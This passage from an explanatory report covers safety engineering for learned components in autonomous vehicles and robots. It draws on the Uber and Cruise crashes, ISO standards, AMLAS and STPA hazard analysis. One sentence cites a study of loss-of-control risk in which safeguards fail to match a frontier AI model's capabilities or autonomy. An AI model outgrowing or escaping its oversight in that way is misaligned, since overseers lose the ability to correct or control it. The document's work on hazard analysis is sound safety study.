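The braking rules removed most of the remaining chance of avoiding the collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, and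 not merely to make it less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 18 mph at impact, compared with the actual 39 mph. Brakes take time to build up force, so the impact speed would have been somewhat higher than 18 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

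The only safeguard left was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

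ISO published ISO 21448 four years after the crash, but its terms fit most of these factors:

| Factor | Failure or condition? | Nearest term in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Condition, unless Uber had set a requirement that it missed | Performance insufficiency |
| Software discarded her earlier positions | Condition | Insufficiency of specification |
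| No provision for people crossing away from crossings | Condition | Insufficiency of specification |
| System delayed braking, then withheld it | Condition | Insufficiency of specification |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Condition | Insufficiency of specification |
| Operator was watching a phone | Failure | Foreseeable indirect misuse |
| One operator, with little oversight | Condition | No close equivalent |
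| Woman crossed away from a crossing, pushing a bicycle | Neither, because she was outside the system | Triggering condition |

The first row is debatable. Uber presumably intended its software to recognise pedestrians, so the wrong classifications were malfunctions under the broad wording of ISO 26262. The braking delay is harder to call a malfunction, because it worked as Uber designed it to.

The operator's inattention is the only clear failure in the table, and only if the system includes people. The NTSB named it as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The investigators also attributed the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong. That risk was present in the test programme long before this operator picked up a phone, and another operator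 would have faced it too. The investigators cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable driving system might have made the operator a weaker safeguard.

The crash involved a hazardous scenario that Uber already knew about. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The company relied on the operator to handle the danger. Searching for more scenarios would not have helped unless someone had also acted on this one.

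Most of the changes Uber made after the crash addressed dangerous conditions. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also removed the braking delay, let the system brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second employee back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had already studied this accident, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

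### TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800

TR 5469 follows the tradition of IEC 61508, which is mainly concerned with failure. It recommends drawing up fault models, which are simplified lists of what could go wrong, for the training data, the model and the learning process. On this approach, the missing costumes are a fault that the developers introduced during training, and the missed pedestrian is close to a systematic failure. But TR 5469 also accepts that complex, incompletely defined surroundings create a kind of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments don't cover.

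They therefore sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

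TR 5469, published in January 2024, is non-binding guidance, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will include requirements in Part 1. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

ISO has a more specific document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that this document applies to the AI system and its models, and that builders should use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Builders do not have to decide whether the system's missing the man in the costume was a failure before they address it.

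*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for AI. They include a definition of the inputs the system will receive, safety analyses, and functional insufficiencies discovered during operation. Because these insufficiencies can lead to new requirements, the same kind of miss may be classified differently later. The first time the delivery vehicle misses someone in a carnival costume, the cause may be a gap in the specification. If the builders then require the detector to find 99 in 100 people in costume, and the next version finds only 90, that version has failed to meet that requirement.

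Somebody still has to choose the figure of 99. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards do not provide a way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The delivery vehicle's builders could likewise find guidance on meeting a limit of one missed pedestrian in 100, but not on whether that limit was strict enough for the streets where the vehicle drives.

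## When a model's wrong output becomes a hazard

Test scores and training loss functions usually count every missed pedestrian equally, whether the person is behind a fence or has just stepped off the kerb in front of the vehicle. One detector can therefore be much more dangerous than another with the same score.

### What a test score leaves out

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. If only 5 in every 100 images from the delivery vehicle's camera contain a person, a detector that never marks anybody is 95 per cent accurate. Developers therefore also measure recall, the share of the people present that the detector marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are correct. This detector has a recall of zero. But *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites work by Berry showing that even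 recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation.

Errors of the same kind can have very different effects. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph.

Whether a missed detection is dangerous also depends on when it happens. At 15 kilometres an hour on dry paving, the delivery vehicle needs about 4.3 metres to stop once it has detected someone. If the detector loses a person 30 metres away for half a second, the vehicle still has plenty of room to stop. If a person steps out from behind a van six metres ahead and the detector takes half a second to find them, the vehicle has only 3.9 metres left and hits them at about 6 kilometres an hour.

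The effect also depends on what the output controls. The same miss may have no effect if a laser scanner can apply the brake independently, but nothing corrects it if only the detector's output can trigger the brake.

### Five missed frames in a row

How long an error lasts can matter more than how often errors occur. Suppose the detector misses a person in 2 per cent of frames, a frame being one image from the camera, and that five misses in a row create a hazard. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability that any given five frames are all misses is

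0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032,

or about 3 in a billion.

Real misses are rarely independent, because consecutive frames are almost the same picture. A low sun that hides a woman in one frame will still be hiding her a tenth of a second later. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of five in a row is

0.02 × 0.9⁴ = 0.013,

or about 1.3 per cent. Both detectors miss 2 per cent of frames, but the second is about four million times more likely to miss a given five in a row.

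The second detector has the same overall miss rate as the first because it loses people less often but for longer. Its runs of misses last ten frames on average, while the first detector's usually last one.

If the camera takes ten frames a second and a person is in view for five seconds, the first detector has about a 1 in 7 million chance of missing five frames in a row at some point, and the second has about a 7 per cent chance. Over the whole encounter, the gap between them narrows to a factor of about half a million, because one long run of misses contains several overlapping sets of five.

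A common remedy is for the controller to keep a person in its record for a short time after the detector loses them. If it does so for five frames, it takes ten misses in a row to create a hazard, but the second detector's probability of creating one falls only from 1.3 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The builders would do better to find out what causes the long runs of misses.

The figure of 0.9 is invented. The builders would have to measure the real one on continuous video, because they can't measure it on a test set of unrelated photographs, however large.

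### Weighting errors by expected use

A test set can also mislead when its mix of easy and difficult images differs from the mix on the street. Dong and colleagues propose a measure that corrects for this, the probability of misclassification per random input. It depends on the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input the system may receive in use.

They divide the possible inputs into m small cells. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall probability of misclassification is

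λ = Op₁λ₁ + … + Opₘλₘ.

As an example with two cells, suppose the pedestrian detector gets 1 per cent of ordinary daylight images wrong and 10 per cent of images with a low sun. Its error rate is 5.5 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of each. With no change to the detector, λ is about 1.2 per cent on a summer route where 2 per cent of images have a low sun, and 4.6 per cent on a winter route where 40 per cent do.

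Real images need far more cells. Dong and colleagues make each cell so small that every image in it should have the same correct label. They generate slight variations of an image and count how often the model gets them wrong. If a cell contains no labelled example, they take the model's majority answer as correct. This would hide any mistake the model makes consistently throughout the cell. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a model performs very badly.

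The first example is a set of points on a square, from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The model's average error over all cells was 0.30 per cent, but weighting the cells by expected use raised it to 0.49 per cent. Most errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where points also occurred most often. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the estimate considerably.

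Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to provoke mistakes. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. But it lowered the estimated probability of misclassification in use, because the model coped better with slight variations, so a developer who compared only test errors would have chosen the model with the higher estimated probability.

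Adversarial training also helped in a simulation of an underwater robot that had to recognise objects such as pipes and gas tanks. The results were less encouraging for a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign. Its mean average precision, a score that combines recall, precision and how well the model locates objects, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a model less reliable overall.

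The measure treats successive inputs as independent, which is an important limit for moving machines. The two detectors in the five-frame example would both have a λ of 0.02. Engineers can count only dangerous errors, such as reading a red light as green, but that does not show how long the errors last. Dong and colleagues leave detection timing and object tracking to future work.

### How much control the software has

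The Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software functions by how much control they have over hardware and how much opportunity there is for someone or something else to intervene. It then combines this grade with the severity of the worst mishap to give a criticality level from 1, the most demanding, to 5. For a mishap that could kill someone, the levels are as follows:

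| Category | What the software does | Example from the delivery vehicle | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no planned opportunity for anyone or anything else to intervene | The detector's output alone determines whether the vehicle brakes | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | A separate laser scanner can also apply the brake | 1 |
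| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | After an emergency stop, a supervisor and two other sensors must confirm that the way is clear | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A planner uses the detector's records to choose quieter streets | 3 |
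| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety-related information | The detector counts passers-by for a market researcher | 5 |

The same parameter file could appear in every row. Categories 1 and 2 also include software that controls less dangerous hardware, where the criticality would be lower.

The grade determines how much work the developers must do. At level 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At level 2 they may omit the code analysis. The standard uses this scheme instead of an estimated failure rate because it is very hard to determine the probability that a particular software function will fail.

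That is a sensible way to decide what to examine most closely, but it suits learned components poorly. The extra task at the most demanding level is analysing the code, which reveals very little about which pedestrians a detector will miss. The category can also be too lenient when a safeguard exists mainly in the documentation, as in Tempe, where Uber's operator was supposed to be able to intervene but was watching a phone.

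### Two crashes involving Cruise robotaxis

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was following an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's software had correctly identified both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one from the car's sensors. Cruise told NHTSA that the software could wrongly treat the hidden front section as still moving forward and predict that the rear would move with it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles, Claims Journal reported.

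The software had detected the rear of the bus directly in front of the car, but according to Koopman and Widen, the tracking system disregarded the back half of the bus in favour of the front. Its prediction was reasonable for a moment after the front disappeared, but became dangerous because the software kept using it while the bus slowed.

The crash on 2 October 2023 was far more serious. A woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from its report:

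| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Software predicts that the woman will clear the robotaxi's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan suggest a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | Software stops tracking her, though it still detects her intermittently |
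| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi begins to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | Software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops for the last time |

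The robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun to brake as soon as she entered its lane. It could also have driven more cautiously after the Nissan hit her. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision, but Exponent concluded that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

The second movement is the clearest case of a wrong output becoming a hazard. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Pulling over is usually sensible after a scrape along the side of the car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane might be hit from behind. But this time a person was under the car, and the manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

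Exponent found that three errors led to the dragging, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software incorrectly identified the woman's location, the point of impact on the car, and the car's own position. The woman was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

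Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as evidence that builders need to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. Even without a correct classification, the software had enough information to call for caution. It had recently tracked a pedestrian next to a car that then braked hard, and it had just recorded an impact. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without investigating.

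The choice to move again depended on how certain the software needed to be. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car, D the harm of dragging them, and B the harm of leaving the car in the lane. Pulling over does less expected harm than staying put only if

p × D < B, or p < B/D.

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is unless the chance of a person underneath is below 1 in 10,000. That ratio is invented, and blocking the lane would be worse if it held up a fire engine. But a side impact being the most likely explanation is clearly not enough reason to move. The software needed strong evidence that nobody was underneath, and it had little.

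Remote staff could not supply that evidence in time. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over when they connected to it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This would have prevented the dragging even if the software were no better at recognising people, provided that the staff looked carefully at the video.

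Cruise recalled 950 systems in November 2023. The company attributed the hazard to the collision detection subsystem, which could wrongly cause a car to try to move to the side of the road after a crash (NHTSA, 2023).

### From a hazard to a requirement for the model

Engineers can try to prevent such problems by working backwards from a hazard to what the model must do. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, does this in six stages. Developers first establish what the whole system needs from the learned component, then translate this into requirements for the model. They collect suitable data, train the model, check it against the requirements, and test it again inside the system. At each stage they record evidence for a safety case.

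Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They derive a requirement for its sign detector as follows:

1. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping because it has not detected a sign.
2. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
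3. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car will encounter in 1,000 miles, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
4. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they use the frame rate and the rules of the car's decision software to work out how many of those frames must contain a detection.
5. They use the car's highest speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road to work out how far away detection must begin.
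6. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the second and third steps. Suppose the engineers accept one missed sign in 10,000 miles, and the car passes 200 signs in every 1,000 miles. That allows the car to miss one sign in 2,000. At 30 mph the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second would produce about 60 frames. The detector would have to find the sign in 57 of them.

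False detections also need a limit, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues require the probability of a false stop sign to be below 1 per cent in each frame. At ten frames a second, this would permit a false sign about every ten seconds, so the requirement is adequate only if the car does not brake in response to a single frame. They also require the detector to place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

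The next stage turns these three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the model must reach in rain and fog, in different kinds of light, and when the sign is damaged or half hidden. Developers can test this with standard tools, but it loses some of the original meaning because mean average precision pools the results for all the signs in a test set. A detector that found 19 signs in 20 perfectly and never found the other could score about 0.95. It would pass despite missing signs 100 times as often as the one in 2,000 allowed in the invented example.

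Paterson and colleagues partly guard against this. The tests with hidden and damaged signs might expose the problem, and the developers have to justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the original three requirements. They can do this through expert review or by simulating a car whose detector only just meets the target. Still, it would be safer to keep a separate limit on how often the detector misses a whole sign.

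### Requirements for errors that persist

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) include such a limit on duration in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their example is a car that uses a learned lane detector to keep to the centre of a motorway lane. The car must stay within the safe area of the road with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour. From this they derive a requirement that its estimated position in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. If the detector loses the lane markings, the car may estimate their position from earlier frames for no more than 0.94 seconds. A similar time limit might have helped the Cruise car behind the bus.

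They then calculate how accurate the detector must be, assuming that errors tend to persist and that each wrong frame makes the next one 1.05 times as likely to be wrong. On that assumption, the error rate must stay below 2.7 per cent, so accuracy must be above 97.3 per cent. Multiplying 143 such probabilities together does give this limit, but the same formula makes the probability of an error exceed 1 after about 75 frames. The 97.3 per cent is therefore better treated as an illustration than as a target.

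The final requirement is lower still, an accuracy of 88.9 per cent. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests justify the difference, but they leave the full derivation to later work. The omission matters because the lower figure allows about four times as many errors. The case study shows that engineers can trace a requirement from a hazard to a model, but the last step relies heavily on judgement.

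Shahbeigi and colleagues are more convincing about errors that a particular input always produces. If the delivery vehicle's detector misses every person in a carnival costume, the probability of another miss in the next frame is 1 for as long as the person is in view. Setting a minimum average accuracy does not solve this problem. They conclude that developers must eliminate such errors before release and repeat the safety process if testing finds any reproducible failure.

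### What the 2025 survey found lacking

Shahbeigi and Hawkins reviewed research on safety requirements for learned components earlier in 2025. According to their survey, AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, specifies what engineers need to demonstrate but lacks detailed methods for writing the requirements, judging whether they are good enough, or tracing them back to the needs of the system.

Traceability was the most serious gap. The survey found few practical ways to connect a system's safety goals with a model that developers keep retraining. One proposal used six modelling techniques and a matrix to link their elements, but did not explain why the links held. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding a written argument to each link, explaining why meeting the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. In the stop sign example, the argument would have to explain why a score of 0.90 prevents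 the car from missing whole signs.

Researchers had no agreed definition of robustness. Many studied a single kind of disturbance, such as image noise, without considering where the system would operate. Data requirements were similarly vague, because terms such as "complete" and "correct" mean little without a benchmark to compare the data with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that provided such a benchmark.

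Even the labels used to count errors can be unreliable. In an experiment described in the survey, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time on average. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a person half hidden by a van or a reflection in a shop window could cause similar disagreement. A requirement of 99 per cent recall is hard to check if the labellers disagree about more than 1 per cent of the people.

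AMLAS also assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system have already identified its safety requirements correctly. The method could help them specify how reliably a robotaxi's software must detect a person under the car, but only if somebody had first recognised that moving the car with a person underneath was a hazard.

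## Finding hazards by analysing the whole system

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for recognising such hazards before anyone is hurt. Leveson and Thomas built it on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can result from a broken part or from a command that is wrong, late or missing. Analysts start with the outcomes people want to avoid and work back to the commands that could lead to them, including those from people and organisations.

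### Turning hazards into constraints

Suppose the delivery vehicle's builders, the city and some residents agree on three losses: death or injury, damage to property, and undelivered parcels. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses. A hazard has to be a state the designers never want, such as "the vehicle is too close to a person for its speed". "The vehicle is near a person" is too broad, because a customer has to touch the vehicle to take out a parcel.

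Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint:

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The vehicle is too close to a person or object for its speed | Injury, damage | The vehicle must be able to stop before it reaches a person or object |
| H2. The vehicle blocks a fire engine or ambulance | Injury, damage | The vehicle must leave room for emergency vehicles |
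| H3. The vehicle is stranded with parcels on board | Undelivered parcels | The vehicle must be able to finish its round or return to the depot |

Nobody can guarantee that a vehicle will meet the first constraint on a street where people step out from behind vans. Analysts often add a second constraint for when the vehicle breaks the first, such as requiring it to brake as hard as it can.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of constraint for a parcel drone. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, it must detect this and avoid a collision. But the drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second. Flying straight at a tree at that speed, it would cover the last 0.25 metres in about a sixtieth of a second, which leaves almost no time to react. The designers would need a wider margin or a lower speed near trees to make the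 second constraint achievable.

### Who controls what

In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or device that gives commands to something else or limits what it can do. These commands and limits are control actions, and the information that comes back is feedback. Analysts usually draw all this as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. A simple version for the delivery vehicle has five levels:

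| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City licensing office | Delivery company | Grant, restrict or withdraw the permit | Incident reports |
| Company managers | Developers and supervisors | Set routes, staffing and deadlines | Delivery figures, complaints |
| Developers | Detector and control software | Choose and label photographs, retrain, install updates | Test results, recorded images |
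| Remote supervisor | Vehicle | Send it out, stop it, let it move again | Video, speed, alerts |
| Control software | Brake and motor | Apply or release the brake, set the speed | Detector's output, wheel speed, brake pressure |

The pedestrian detector supplies feedback, not commands, to the control software, which keeps a record of where people are and uses it to decide when to brake. Engineers call this record the software's process model. The equivalent for a human controller is a mental model. Dobbe quotes Leveson's observation that accidents often happen when a controller's process model does not match the actual situation.

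Dobbe also lists four things a controller needs, which analysts can check for each row. For example, to decide whether the vehicle may move again after an emergency stop, the remote supervisor needs a goal (nobody may be in the way), a means of acting on it (a command that holds the brake), a view of the situation, and an accurate understanding of the vehicle. If the only camera is on the roof, the supervisor cannot see a child crouching against the front bumper. A supervisor who assumes the detector would have found the child also lacks an accurate understanding of the vehicle.

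The hazards analysts find depend heavily on whom they include in the analysis. If they had drawn only the vehicle, they would have had no reason to ask about training photographs or staffing. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, accept that careless analysts can leave out the people and organisations that matter. They add that a diagram of commands and feedback is not very good at capturing relationships such as joint decisions and social influence.

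### Testing each command in four ways

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and in the worst surroundings. Analysts take each command in turn and ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here are some answers for two of the delivery vehicle's commands:

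| | Control software applies the brake | Supervisor lets the vehicle move again |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not brake when somebody is in the vehicle's path (H1) | The supervisor does not move the vehicle out of an ambulance's way (H2) |
| Given when harmful | It brakes hard with a cyclist close behind (H1) | The supervisor releases the vehicle while a child is crouching in front of it (H1) |
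| Mistimed | On wet paving, it brakes only when the person is five metres away (H1) | The supervisor releases the vehicle before the delayed video shows the child (H1) |
| Wrong duration | It releases the brake before the vehicle has stopped (H1) | Does not apply, because this is a single command |

A full entry states the command, who gives it, what is wrong with it, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because not braking is safe on an empty street.

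Analysts can turn these entries into requirements too. For example, "brakes too late on wet paving" becomes "must brake before the person is within stopping distance". Working out that distance for wet paving, about 6.4 metres, shows that the builders' five-metre rule leaves too little room to stop.

The same questions apply to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. An analyst who asked when it would be harmful to pull over after a collision could have identified the case where somebody is under the car. STPA would have required Cruise's engineers to ask that question, but it could not have ensured that they thought of this case, which is easy to identify in hindsight.

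### Explaining an unsafe command

In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The control software might fail to brake for a woman in the vehicle's path for several reasons:

- The detector misses her against a low sun, so the software's record shows an empty road.
- The detector finds her, but the software ignores any detection that lasts less than half a second, because its programmers wanted fewer false alarms.
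- The detector's output arrives late because the vehicle's computer is also uploading video.
- A supervisor has switched off automatic braking after a morning of unnecessary stops.

Analysts also consider cases where the software gives the correct command but the vehicle does not carry it out, perhaps because the brake has failed. Of all these scenarios, a better detector would help only with the low sun, and a second sensor might work equally well there.

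Thomas (2024) explains the crash of a spacecraft like the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. The computer took an unsafe control action, switching off the thrusters in mid-air, because a false touchdown signal had made its process model wrong.

The scenarios do not include probabilities. An analyst can list the low sun and the busy computer without knowing whether either happens daily or once in ten years. Dobbe defends this approach by arguing that a single probability can cover many dangerous situations that nobody has spelled out. That is a good reason not to start with probabilities, but the company still needs them to decide whether to buy a second sensor or a faster computer, and to show that the vehicle stays within a published limit on collisions. Engineers have to estimate these frequencies separately, but they can use the scenarios as a list of what to count.

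### When the controller is learned

In the delivery vehicle, ordinary code makes the braking decision, so engineers can look up whether its record contained a person at a given moment, but not why the detector missed someone. Their task would be harder if a single network turned camera images directly into brake and motor commands, because there might be no readable record of people and no separate braking rule to examine.

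Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA for controllers like this one, which learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible (reinforcement learning). They cannot work through the network's logic one command at a time, so they divide the drone's mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and test what the drone does in each. They also propose making the tests harder by hiding up to half of the drone's field of view, delaying its sensor data by up to five frames, or adding winds of up to 40 mph.

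If the drone lands badly in high winds, its developers can give it more practice in wind, penalise hard landings during training, and then test it again. They can also ban flights in winds stronger than those in which it has landed safely.

Unlike ordinary STPA, these tests roughly estimate how often an unsafe action occurs, but they reveal only the problems that the chosen disturbances provoke. Senczyszyn and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the trained controller and still rely on people to interpret the results. Retraining to fix one problem can also cause another. A drone that practises mostly in wind might become worse at avoiding trees, so the developers need to retest every phase.

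### Data and retraining as control actions

Analysts can also investigate a learned component by examining the developers' row of the control structure. When the detector misses a woman against a low sun, they can ask the four questions about the choice of photographs. Perhaps nobody ordered any from winter mornings. The data team might have deleted images with glare because they looked like bad photographs, added the missing images only after the company installed the detector, or stopped taking photographs at the end of the summer. Analysts can check all of these without understanding the detector's parameters.

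Retraining can be unsafe even when it improves the detector's average score, because supervisors who learned where the old version struggled may now be watching the wrong streets. Rismani and colleagues describe a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which covers the most advanced AI models, includes a similar problem among its eight hazards, where safeguards do not match a deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

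### Three AI projects

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems to see what AI developers would need to change. The first was a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second was Canadian research software that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and the third was a generic text-to-image generator for artists making storyboards. Before doing the analyses, Rismani talked to developers and, for the image generator, interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. The co-authors reviewed the results.

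They divided each project into three parts and drew a control diagram for each. For the sepsis model they listed 9 unsafe control actions in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use. For the image generator they found 22 in data processing, 16 in combining the model with its filters and 9 in an artist's use of it. They found 17 in the operation of the insulin device, where the patient had no direct way to give feedback to the pump or the dosing software.

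The sepsis analysis lists a hazard that an accuracy test could miss. The model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection, and the hazard is that its training data contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspected one, perhaps the record of a test the doctor ordered. A model trained on such data could score very well on old records and still give no early warning.

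The hospital's rules also change the control structure. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is feedback they can use when deciding what to do. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors. The model is the same in both cases, but a false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment when doctors have to act on it.

For the image generator, many of the unsafe actions came from poor coordination between two teams. In one scenario, the safety team has too many reviews and sends its filtering requirements late, so the product team launches with old filters. Testing the image model alone would not reveal this problem.

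Some of the listed hazards are too loose. "The system creates a training dataset that is mislabeled" counts as a hazard only because the analysts treated data collection as a system of its own. Doing so brings back the long lists of weaknesses that Leveson's definition was meant to avoid. For the delivery vehicle, it would be better to keep the three hazards of the whole system and treat bad labelling as an unsafe control action that can lead to H1.

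The study shows that people can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but it doesn't show what proportion of the hazards they will find. Nobody repeated the analyses independently. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the results, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. The sepsis model was running without influencing treatment and the insulin software was still at the research stage, so neither could provide accident data to compare with the predictions.

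The analysis took 10 to 12 hours for each part of the image generator. Google's pilot study of its online services took considerably more time, with two engineers working part-time for five months. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is more direct evidence that STPA is useful, but it is Google's own judgement and concerns the reliability of services, not injuries.

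### A robot for mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA during the design of MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the positions required for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. The robot uses thermal cameras to estimate the patient's posture and force sensors to adjust its support.

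The researchers worked with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries to describe the procedure in eight stages. They used a method called SHARD, which applies guide words such as "early" and "late", to look for technical and procedural problems. They used STPA only for what patients and radiographers might do. They found 35 unsafe control actions and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading the robot's status or trusting the robot too much.

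For example, a radiographer might take the X-ray before the patient is steady, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position. Either could happen even when every part of the robot is working correctly. Errors by both radiographers and patients clustered in the stages where the robot determines the patient's posture and moves its arms, and far fewer occurred during start-up.

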